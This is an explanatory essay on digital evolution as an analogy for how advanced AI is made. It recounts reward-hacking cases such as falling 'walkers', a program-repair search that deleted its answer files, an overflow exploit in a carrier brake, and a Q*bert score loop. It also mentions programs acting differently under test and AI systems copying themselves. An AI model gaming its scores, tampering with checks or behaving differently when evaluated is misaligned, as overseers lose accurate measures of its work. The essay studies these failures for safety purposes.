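# Digital evolution as a model for how advanced AI is produced, and what its unintended results mean for safety

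## What digital evolution is, and three ways it could resemble the making of advanced AI

Digital evolution is evolution run inside a computer. The computer makes slightly altered copies of short programs, lists of numbers, neural networks, or simulated creatures with bodies and joints, and some of these leave more copies than others. Biologists use it to study evolution faster than any living species allows, and engineers use it to find designs they could not work out by hand. For decades, both groups have also reported surprising results that met the experimenter's written measure of success but did not do what the experimenter wanted.

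AI safety researchers are interested in those surprises because the makers of AI systems also write down a measure of success and leave an automatic process to meet it. It is not obvious that the comparison holds, because the large AI systems of 2026 get most of their abilities from gradient descent, which is a different process. Saying that AI development is "like evolution" can also mean several things, which need different evidence.

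### The conditions for evolution

Evolution does not require DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three conditions for evolution: replication, variation and differential fitness. Something must make copies that resemble their originals (heredity), the copies must vary, and some variants must leave more copies than others.

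*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes the 1970 wording of an older formulation by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which adds that fitness itself has to be heritable. If a program leaves many copies only because the computer happened to clear a different part of its memory, the program's descendants inherit no advantage, and no improvements accumulate over generations.

### An evolutionary algorithm, step by step

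Engineers create these conditions in evolutionary algorithms, search methods that repeatedly vary a set of candidate solutions and copy the ones that score best. The score comes from a fitness function, code that takes a candidate and returns a number. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness function measures how far it walks before it falls. Here is how that might work with five candidates and invented numbers.

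Each candidate is a controller, the program that moves the robot's legs. In this toy version, a controller has just three settings. The computer chooses them at random for controllers A to E, runs each controller in a simulator and records how far the robot travels.

| Controller | Step length (cm) | Steps per second | Forward lean (degrees) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 |
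| B | 35 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.1 |
| C | 60 | 2.5 | 20 | 0.2 |
| D | 30 | 1.2 | 8 | 2.3 |
| E | 25 | 2.0 | 3 | 0.9 |

D and B went furthest, so the algorithm keeps them as parents and deletes the rest. To get back to five, it carries D over unchanged and makes two copies of each parent, randomly changing one setting in each copy. Then it runs the simulator again.

| Controller | Step length (cm) | Steps per second | Forward lean (degrees) | Distance (m) |
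|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, unchanged | 30 | 1.2 | 8 | 2.3 |
| D1, copy of D | 30 | 1.2 | 10 | 2.6 |
| D2, copy of D | 45 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.7 |
| B1, copy of B | 35 | 1.3 | 5 | 1.4 |
| B2, copy of B | 35 | 1.5 | 14 | 0.3 |

Two of the four altered copies do worse than their parents and two do better. The average distance rises from 0.98 to 1.46 metres. D1 and D become the next parents, and the loop repeats, perhaps for hundreds of rounds. Real algorithms typically use far more candidates, and many mix the settings of two parents, but the cycle of scoring, discarding, copying and varying is the same.

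The algorithm uses only the ranking, not the reason D1 beat D. This makes the method useful when nobody can write down what good walking consists of. It can also produce unwanted results, because the ranking is based on distance, and a robot can cover distance without walking. A controller that threw the robot forward 2.7 metres in one long dive would outrank D1, and most controllers in the next generation would dive too.

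Distance here is a proxy, a measurable score that the algorithm optimises in place of what the designer wants. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designer meant to reward, and the term applies to both evolution and the training of neural networks. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. Unintended optimisation is a broader term for any improvement, through search or selection, of something nobody meant to improve, even where nobody wrote a score.

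Ecoffet and colleagues also distinguish three things people loosely call the "goal" of such a system. The ideal objective is what the experimenter has in mind (a robot that walks). The explicit incentive is the pressure the code actually applies (distance). If the search produces agents that can themselves learn, those agents may have incentives of their own, meaning whatever they in effect pursue, which can differ from both the ideal objective and the explicit incentive. A large neural network might have such incentives, though a controller with three settings does not.

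### Breeders and ecosystems

The walking example is a case of breeder selection, because a person chose the criterion and the algorithm applied it, much as a horse breeder decides which horses to mate. In ecosystem selection, nobody sets a criterion, and whatever persists and spreads becomes common. Lehman and colleagues describe digital worlds that work this way, where self-copying programs compete for processor time or for storage space in which to write their genomes.

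The names come from a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment and that control erodes.

If the genes that make a horse fast also make it nervous, a breeder who selects only for speed will get nervous horses. Biologists call this a correlated response, meaning a change in an unselected trait that is genetically tied to a selected one. Müller and his co-authors worry that something similar could happen with AI. A figure caption in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* predicts that selecting AI for cognitive capacity may weaken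 human control, whereas animal breeders chose traits that left human control over reproduction intact.

### Gradient descent and reinforcement learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, engineers write a loss function, which turns the gap between the network's output and the right answer into a single number. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces it. For a single weight $w$ and loss $L$, the rule is $w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \partial L / \partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take a network that multiplies its input by $w$, with $w = 1$, an input of 2 and a right answer of 6. The output is 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of the error is −16. With $\eta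 = 0.05$ the weight rises to 1.8, the output to 3.6, and the error falls to 5.76. A language model goes through the same procedure with billions of weights, mostly on the task of predicting the next word of a text. There is one network instead of five, no candidate gets thrown away, and calculus picks the direction of each change. (Evolution strategies are a halfway house. They are evolutionary algorithms that perturb a network's weights at random many times, score each perturbed version, and move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well.)

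Reinforcement learning is used for tasks where an attempt can be scored but nobody can supply the right answer. The system acts, a reward function scores what it did, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For instance, a language model might write eight versions of a program, three of which pass an automatic test. Training then adjusts the weights to make programs like those three more probable. In large networks, this adjustment is usually done by gradient descent too. The reward is a proxy in the same sense that distance was, because passing the test stands in for a program that works.

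### Three claims about advanced AI

Someone who says that the making of advanced AI resembles digital evolution may be making any of these claims:

- (a) People may build advanced AI by evolutionary search itself.
- (b) Gradient training behaves like evolution in the respects that matter.
- (c) AI systems undergo selection once people copy and replace them in large numbers, whatever method trained them.

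Carry-over is the claim that a dynamic seen in simple digital evolution also operates in large modern AI systems. A person can accept carry-over for one of the three possible resemblances and reject it for the others.

**Claim (a): evolutionary search builds the AI.** The best-known proposal of this kind is the computer scientist Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019). Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm that learns as much as possible by itself. It would search for network architectures and the learning algorithms those networks use, and generate the environments in which they learn. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone eventually has to assemble dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine.

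He considers the generation of environments the least understood part. An algorithm called POET is an example of what he has in mind. It starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, POET copies the course with small changes. The algorithm keeps a new course only if that course is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots, then moves the best of those robots onto it to train further. Robots that learned on one course can replace robots stuck on another.

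Two arguments support the proposal. First, learned systems have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones, in computer vision and elsewhere. Second, Clune argues that this is the only approach already known to be possible, because Darwinian evolution on Earth has produced general intelligence once, though he allows that nobody may ever build an AI-generating algorithm. The difficulty is that evolution took an enormous amount of computation. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that his route was more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first. He also thought it more dangerous, because designers would have less control over the resulting values, and a simulated world built on ruthless competition might favour deception or violence.

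Clune, however, objects to the label "evolutionary approach". The outer search can use an evolutionary algorithm, but it can also use gradient-based methods. Claim (a) therefore has a strict version, in which the search is evolutionary, and a looser version, in which it is some open-ended automatic search. Clune holds the looser version. Hybrids also exist, such as LLM-driven program evolution, in which a large language model writes the variations for an evolutionary search over programs.

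Under the strict version, the same evolutionary process produces advanced AI, but with bigger candidates, so earlier results could carry over directly. They might not if better fitness functions or more competent candidates made the old surprises rare. The relevant evidence would be a record of evolutionary searches over language models and their programs, showing how often the winners exploited the score and whether that became more or less common as the searches grew. This record would provide little evidence about systems made without evolutionary search.

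**Claim (b) is that gradient training behaves like evolution.** This claim matters most for the models in use today, and writers often rely on it without stating it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a network trained by gradient descent could come to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. It gives humans as the famous example, since evolution "optimised" them for offspring and they act out of pleasure, love and curiosity. That example is evidence about networks only if gradient training resembles evolution in this respect.

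Opinions differ on how close the two processes are. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes gradient descent as cumulative selection on a network's parameters, but grants that the gradient biases the variation and that the process is not natural selection. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) places the variation in the random starting weights, some of which training amplifies and others it shrinks. On this account, the cycle runs only once, because nothing generates new variation afterwards. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) argues that the equations of evolution have the form of gradient ascent.

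Claim (b) needs a separate argument for each dynamic, though, because one may carry over when another does not. Reward hacking seems to require only an optimiser and an imperfect score, and reinforcement learning has both. Parasitism, in which one program uses another's copying machinery to copy itself, requires a population of things that copy themselves, and a single network in training is not such a population.

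Mathematical theory can support the analogy between digital evolution and AI training by showing that a given dynamic follows from features both processes share. Experiments can support it by training the same system with both evolution and gradient descent. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) did this for a small classifier made of reacting chemicals, and the two methods reached comparable performance. But no two runs ended with an identical network, and under gradient descent five of the strongest links recurred in most solutions. Similar scores therefore do not establish that two methods produce the same internal structure, which is what matters for concerns about goals. Observations of gradient-trained models also help, but finding a model that reward hacks shows only that reward hacking happens, not that evolution was the right guide to it.

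**Claim (c) is that AI systems undergo selection after training.** *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to the whole population of AI systems. The systems vary, because different users want different things. Successors resemble their predecessors, because even developers who train a model from scratch reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Some systems spread further than others, because people adopt them and competitors imitate them. This kind of selection doesn't require the systems to have offspring. Hendrycks compares it to what happened with web browsers, where Chrome spread, its rivals imitated it and Internet Explorer died out.

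Boudry and Friederich object that these conditions are easy to meet. They argue that a process can meet all of them and still be only marginally Darwinian, particularly when its changes are large designed leaps and people with foresight choose which to keep. They compare AI development to domestication, in which the breeder may well select for docility, but agree that AI systems reproducing on their own, without supervision, could be a grave danger. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that human-controlled breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can test only behaviour, and rare catastrophic failures may not appear in tests. They cite reports of AI systems copying themselves, but add that the copying is not yet a consequence of evolution.

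Carry-over under claim (c) would show up in the population, not in any one training run, because traits that get a system copied would become common although nobody asked for them. To establish this, researchers would need records of which systems people copy and replace, which traits their successors keep, and whether those traits caused the copying. They can use formal models to work out what would follow if the conditions held. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), for example, simulates six types of AI that start in equal numbers and tracks their shares over 200 generations, but the simulation cannot show that real deployments meet its assumptions. Researchers would also have to measure how far a given deployment has moved from breeder towards ecosystem selection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction useful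 but hard to apply in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds, and they propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to the checks that AI systems already go through.

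## First-hand reports of evolution meeting the score and missing the purpose

Most accounts of reward hacking in digital evolution began as stories that researchers told each other. Jeff Clune heard them as a doctoral student at Michigan State University, where people presenting their work in lab meetings would mention that a funny thing had happened while they were setting up the experiment. The stories were rarely published. Dusan Misevic, a digital evolution researcher, told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2018) that papers have no room for how things went wrong "at month five out of a two-year long project". By the time researchers write the paper, they have fixed the bug, which usually has nothing to do with their hypothesis.

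Clune, Misevic and Joel Lehman decided to collect the stories before the people who knew them left the field. They sent a call to digital evolution mailing lists, received about 90 submissions, and made co-authors of the people whose stories they chose. The first preprint by Lehman and colleagues, from 2018, has 27 anecdotes from over 50 researchers. The 2020 version, in the journal *Artificial Life*, has 32 anecdotes.

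The collection has four categories. "Selection gone wild" (called "misspecified fitness functions" in the journal version) covers scores that failed to capture what the researcher wanted. "Unintended debugging" covers results that exploited a fault in the software or hardware. A third category covers solutions that were better than anyone expected, and a fourth covers results that resembled something in biology, such as the parasites that appeared in Tierra, a system of self-copying programs.

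### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In "selection gone wild", the computer calculates the score correctly, but the score doesn't capture what the researcher wanted. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. They compare it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to maximise it. They argue that it happens because a loophole is often easier to reach than the intended solution.

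In work published as *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. A small neural network drove each creature's joints, and evolution could change both the body and the network. The score was the creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but he got tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over.

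Simple arithmetic shows why tall bodies scored well. If a rigid tower topples without its base slipping, its centre of mass, which starts halfway up, ends up half the tower's height to one side. A 10-metre tower moves its centre by 5 metres and so averages 0.5 metres per second over a 10-second trial, without any working joints. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Random mutation can easily make a body taller, whereas walking requires several joints to move in coordination. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further. He fixed the experiment by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement, so a tower would already be lying on the ground when scoring began.

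Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, at first scoring each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Many creatures did jump (they were about 15 cm tall and cleared about 7 cm), but occasionally the algorithm produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would score almost nothing, but this repair failed.

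In the next experiments, some creatures scored nearly ten times better. Krcah watched them and found they weren't jumping. Each had a long thin pole for a body, with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air. Krcah's new score blocked one way of turning body length into height but still allowed another. The collection doesn't report a third version of the score.

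GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty computer programs, produced similar results. The user writes a set of tests, and a candidate program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Also testing that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out. A human programmer would take that requirement for granted, and Lehman and colleagues note that people write such tests with human programmers in mind.

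In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores although their code was clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate full marks. This is worse than an ordinary loophole because the algorithm can't select good programs over bad ones when they all have the same score.

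A third team capped the processor time a program could use, to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that in all of these cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

Evolution sometimes exploited a loophole in the data. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted neural networks that could learn during their lifetimes which foods were poisonous, so they changed the poisonous items every generation. The best networks ignored the food almost completely. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by reversing its last reward. Presenting the items in random order solved the problem.

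Experts also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to state. An evolved lens system met the formal specification and beat two published designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

### Faults in the simulated world

Researchers often run evolution in a simulator because it is faster than real physics, so they can get through more generations. In the cases that Lehman and colleagues call "unintended debugging", the score may be reasonable, but a fault in the simulator lets candidates earn it in a physically impossible way. This category overlaps with the previous one. GenProg's deleted files could go in either, since a better scoring program would have detected that the files were missing.

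Sims had this trouble too, when he evolved swimmers. A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and his at first used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The errors are small for ordinary motion but build up when things move fast. A weight on a frictionless spring is a simple example. At each step, Euler's method multiplies the spring's energy by

$$1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2,$$

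where $\omega$ is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in seconds. With steps of a hundredth of a second, an oscillation with $\omega = 1$ gains about 1% in energy over one second. With $\omega = 20$, the energy grows about fiftyfold. Real springs gain nothing.

Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the same kind of error let them swim at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. His jumpers exploited a different bug. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, his creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

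Nick Cheney and colleagues found a similar exploit in soft robots made of simulated cells. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells. During one long step, the bottom of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision and pushed it back out. The repeated pushes made the robot vibrate and drift quickly along the ground. The team raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

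Robert Feldt's aircraft brake is the most alarming case if one imagines it outside a computer. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to stop planes landing on an aircraft carrier. A landing plane hooks a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A good controller stops the plane quickly without overstressing the plane, the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

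They worked by creating an enormous force. The number was too large for the simulator to store, so it rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore recorded no stress, which earned a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same controller would have called for an extremely violent stop. The collection doesn't describe how Feldt repaired the simulator. The experience led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

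Another exploit involved winning games by crashing the opposing programs. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tic-tac-toe competition on an infinitely large board, where five in a row wins. Most of the programs searched through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network whose move encoding let it choose very distant squares. Networks that opened with a distant move won a lot of games because the other programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and forfeited. A board a million squares on each side has a trillion squares. There is no report of a repair here either.

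The case nearest to modern AI involves the Atari game Q\*bert. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution strategies to train an agent to play it, with the game's score as the fitness. The agent found a sequence of moves that completed the first level without starting the next one. The platforms blinked, and the agent kept gaining points as it wandered about. This raised the record for such programs from around 24,000 points to nearly a million, which would have looked like a great advance in game playing to anyone who saw only the score. People had been playing Q\*bert for decades, and even its original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

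### Outcomes outside the score

A fitness function also leaves many properties unmeasured, and these can change in ways nobody chose. In early experiments on evolving computer programs, the programs kept growing until the search became very slow. They were full of code that the researchers could delete without changing what the programs did.

The junk instructions protected the programs' offspring from harmful mutations. Suppose one program has 10 instructions and needs all of them, while another does the same job with 40 instructions, of which only 10 matter. A random change to one instruction always hits something important in the short program, but does so only a quarter of the time in the long one. Since most such changes do harm, the long program more often has offspring as good as itself, so longer programs spread even though both kinds have the same score. This optimisation is unintended,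 although the score has no loophole, and it slows later progress because a population full of junk needs many more generations to improve.

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes another kind of unmeasured property. Thompson, who worked at the University of Sussex, evolved circuits on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He measured how well each candidate worked on a real chip rather than in a simulator. The task, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) explains, was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any external components. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly.

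Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. It occupied a 10-by-10 block of cells, some of which had no path of connections to the part that produced the output. He expected to disable those cells safely, but the circuit performed worse when he did. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to some subtle electromagnetic coupling between parts of the chip, though that is closer to a guess than an explanation. The circuit also depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperatures in the lab.

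Thompson wanted a circuit that distinguished the two signals and he got one, so this wasn't reward hacking in the usual sense. But the perfect score would have badly misled someone who wanted a design to put on a thousand chips. Every measurement came from one chip in one room, so selection didn't favour circuits that would work elsewhere. Thompson could find out which cells mattered by disabling them, but not why they mattered, so he had no good way to predict when the circuit would fail.

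When a task is small enough, testing can make up for a missing explanation. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one of several input signals, and got a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team suspected an exploit, but the solution passed a test of every possible case. It turned out to rely on the order in which the software evaluated the rules. A multiplexer with six binary inputs has only 64 cases to test, whereas Thompson couldn't try every temperature on every chip.

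### What the collection can establish

These reports are good evidence that reward hacking happens in digital evolution. They come from the people who ran the experiments, and they cover robots, games, program repair and physics over more than two decades. Some are also backed by recordings. Sims's web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, has a video of outtakes in which his creatures found unexpected ways to cheat, and the collection links to recordings of several other exploits. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, rebuilt Sims's work on ordinary computers and also warned of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines, so the trouble was probably not just one person's careless programming.

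Writing the stories down was worthwhile too. In the podcast interview, Clune himself retold the tic-tac-toe story as a game of Connect Four.

The collection is much weaker evidence about how often reward hacking happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and then picked the best ones. Nobody sent in an account of a run that went as planned, and there is no count of such runs. Ninety submissions could come from a field in which one project in five goes wrong like this, or one in five hundred, depending on how many projects the contributors had worked on. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception", and Clune told the podcast that badly chosen reward functions cause trouble almost daily. They may well be right, but the variety of the stories is mainly evidence that the problem is widespread, not that it is frequent.

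Reports vary in how often the unintended result appeared within a single experiment. Krcah's motionless towers turned up occasionally, while robots in the video game NERO "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up walls, until the developers fixed a bug in the game engine.

The reports are also biased in the other direction, because researchers can report only the exploits they notice. Feldt became suspicious because his brakes performed too well too soon, and Krcah noticed a tenfold jump in scores. A researcher might have mistaken an exploit that improved the score by 5% for progress and published the result. The survey of the field that Lehman and colleagues suggest would help account for unreported uneventful runs, but it would still miss unnoticed exploits. Measuring the rate of exploits properly would require someone to inspect the winning solutions from a sample of finished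 experiments, including apparently successful ones.

The collection can't show how far the pattern extends beyond evolution either. Clune says he heard similar stories from people in reinforcement learning and machine learning, and came to think of them as a property "of optimization in general". His testimony is informed, but nearly all of the published cases are evolutionary, so evidence that the pattern carries over to gradient-trained systems has to come from elsewhere.

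### Whether experience and repair are enough

Many of the exploits seem obvious once explained. Lehman and colleagues defend the experimenters' surprise by warning readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened. The same bias makes the collection hard to use as evidence of how well researchers can predict exploits, since the contributors were recalling their expectations after the fact, in some cases twenty years later. A better test would be for researchers to list the exploits they expect before a run and compare the list with what happens.

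As early as 1994, Sims warned that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", a line Langdon quotes in a bibliography of genetic programming. This general warning gives designers a useful reason to look for bugs, but they can't predict from it which bug will be exploited or what the creature that exploits it will look like.

Lehman and colleagues say that researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do as they gain experience, but they offer no measurements. They say even experienced researchers still get comical results when they first try a new simulation or experiment, so at least part of the skill seems to be familiarity with a particular setup. One of their cases suggests what a more general skill might involve. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and many of the robots spun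 their way there instead of steering. Watson and Ficici found that a huge range of settings produced spinning, while steering needed a delicate balance between the wheels, so a random search was much more likely to find spinning. Someone who could estimate these ranges in advance would have a real basis for prediction, but Watson and Ficici worked them out only after seeing the robots spin.

The authors' other reassuring claim, made in the interview, is that the first few attempts will produce weird results, but researchers then refine the process and "ultimately you will get there". GenProg, Sims's creatures and the soft robots support this. But Krcah's first repair failed, and Charles Ofria needed three designs to stop his self-copying programs from behaving differently under test.

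William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. An evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements and scored them using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next results broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration without finding the arrangement they wanted.

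The repairs that worked were made under unusually favorable conditions. Researchers could see that a result was wrong, often just by watching a video of a creature. They could easily rerun the experiment, and failed attempts hurt nobody, so they could learn about each loophole by letting the algorithm find it. All of this gets harder when a trial takes months, when a bad result looks like a good one, or when the system acts on the real world. GenProg is a small example of the last problem. The program that deleted its answer files removed real files from a computer, and this mattered little only because they were test data.

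The researchers who compiled the collection don't recommend relying on repair in such cases. They told Software Engineering Daily that people should expect their first attempts to go wrong, keep the process in a sandbox where its mistakes can't harm anyone, and never launch it assuming everything is right if an error would be catastrophic. In 2018, they said, most researchers ran their optimisers in a controlled environment and checked the product separately before using it. They were more worried about optimisers deployed directly in the world, which were already becoming more common.

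## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

Most of the cases so far involved a written score. Biologists also study ecosystem selection, in digital worlds where self-copying programs compete without one. These worlds have produced parasites and cheats, even though they have no stated goal and so no loophole to exploit. A related experiment produced programs that behaved differently when they were being tested.

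### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the earliest such worlds, Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected to simulations in which the programmer decides what counts as success, because the organisms are then "not free to invent their own fitness functions". He wanted each program to contain its own copying machinery, so that anything that helped a program copy itself could spread.

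Tierra is a simulated computer with a machine language of 32 instructions. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block of the soup and its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running briefly. Once the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes older programs first, but programs that cause errors move up the queue. About one bit flips for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and bits elsewhere in the soup also flip occasionally.

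Ray wrote the first program by hand. It has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a free block of that size. Then it calls its copy routine, a section of its own code that copies the program into the new block one instruction at a time. The copy gets its own processor, and both programs keep running.

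Ray's rules made parasites possible. A program can write only in its own blocks, but it can read and run any other program's code. A Tierran program calls a routine by giving a short pattern of 0s and 1s rather than an address, and the system searches outwards for the nearest complementary pattern, usually up to a limit of 200 to 400 instructions. The original program marks its copy routine with 1100, so it calls the routine by giving 0011. If the nearest 1100 belongs to a neighbour, the program runs the neighbour's routine instead.

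The first program marks its end with 1110. A single mutation can change the copy routine's marker from 1100 to 1110, which makes it look like the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring inherits only those 45 instructions and lacks the copy routine.

This offspring can't reproduce alone. But if an ordinary program is nearby, the search for 1100 continues past the offspring's own code and finds the neighbour's copy routine. That routine copies whatever block the processor's registers describe, and the registers hold the parasite's address and length, so the neighbour's code makes another parasite. The neighbour isn't directly damaged, but it now has a competitor with only 45 instructions to copy instead of 80. When the parasites crowd out their hosts, most parasites are out of range of a copy routine. Their searches fail, the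 reaper deletes them, and the hosts recover.

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took about half an hour or less on Ray's laptop. Hosts 79 instructions long then evolved some resistance. When Ray placed a parasite between two of these hosts, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. A parasite 51 instructions long later overcame the resistance, although 14 others of the same length could not.

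Hyper-parasites evolved next. An ordinary copy routine ends by returning control to the program that called it. A hyper-parasite's routine keeps control and reloads the registers with the hyper-parasite's own address and length, so the parasite's processor copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives. Some of these evolved into programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on a jump that landed in its neighbour's code. Finally, cheats of 27 instructions evolved that sat between the cooperating programs, intercepted the jumps and used the processor to copy themselves.

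Parasitism in Tierra required only faulty copying and access to other programs' code. It did not require a plan or any knowledge of neighbouring programs, and a program of 27 instructions has neither. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg write that parasites emerge readily in both models and laboratory experiments, and appear to be inevitable in evolving systems of replicators.

Ray didn't set a goal, but he did influence the results. The communities whose ecology he studied in detail were all under selection for small size. One way to create this selection is to give every program the same amount of processor time, so that shorter programs finish copying themselves sooner. Losing the copy routine is a quick way to become shorter. Ray's longest runs removed this advantage by giving processor time in proportion to length. Programs in those runs stayed at around 80 instructions, then jumped to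 lengths between about 400 and 800 within one or two million executed instructions. The wait before the jump ranged from 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, so an observer who had seen it in one run couldn't have predicted when it would happen in the next.

### Avida and the evolution of EQU

Avida, a later system, gives each program private memory, which rules out the kind of parasitism seen in Tierra. It also lets experimenters reward programs with extra processor time for doing calculations. This puts Avida somewhere between breeder and ecosystem selection, because people decide what earns a reward but don't rank the programs or pick the parents. A program with more processor time copies itself sooner, and each offspring overwrites either a program in a nearby cell or its own parent.

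*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. The ability was a logic function called EQU, which compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Given 1100 and 1010, for example, it outputs 1001. The only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND, which outputs a 0 where both inputs are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program has to combine at least five NANDs to perform EQU.

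Each population started with 3,600 identical programs that could copy themselves but couldn't do any logic. The standard environment rewarded nine logic functions. The two simplest each doubled a program's speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then withheld some of the rewards.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
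| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The last row shows how much the intermediate rewards mattered. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tried more variants on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million in the standard environment). That result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Someone who knew the rewards could therefore have predicted a good deal about whether EQU would evolve, and could have made it much less likely by removing only the intermediate rewards.

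The route to EQU would have been much harder to predict. EQU appeared after 51 to 721 mutational steps, although 16 mutations would have been enough in principle. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU program in at least one of the 23 populations that evolved it, so there was no single precursor to watch for. But all 23 parents could perform at least four of the simpler functions, and the median was seven. A count of simpler functions might have given better warning, but testing this would also require the counts from the 27 populations that never evolved EQU.

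EQU sometimes depended on a mutation that was harmful when it occurred. In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU appeared had reduced fitness. Lenski and colleagues reversed each of these mutations in the first program that could perform EQU, and three of the five programs lost the ability. In one of the three, the harmful mutation had disabled a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two programs carried it without EQU, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU, and their descendants took over the population. An observer tracking performance would have dismissed that line one mutation before it gained EQU. The change was also abrupt. In 19 of the 23 populations, a single mutation separated the first EQU program from its parent, so a test of the parent would have shown no EQU.

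### Ofria's screening experiment

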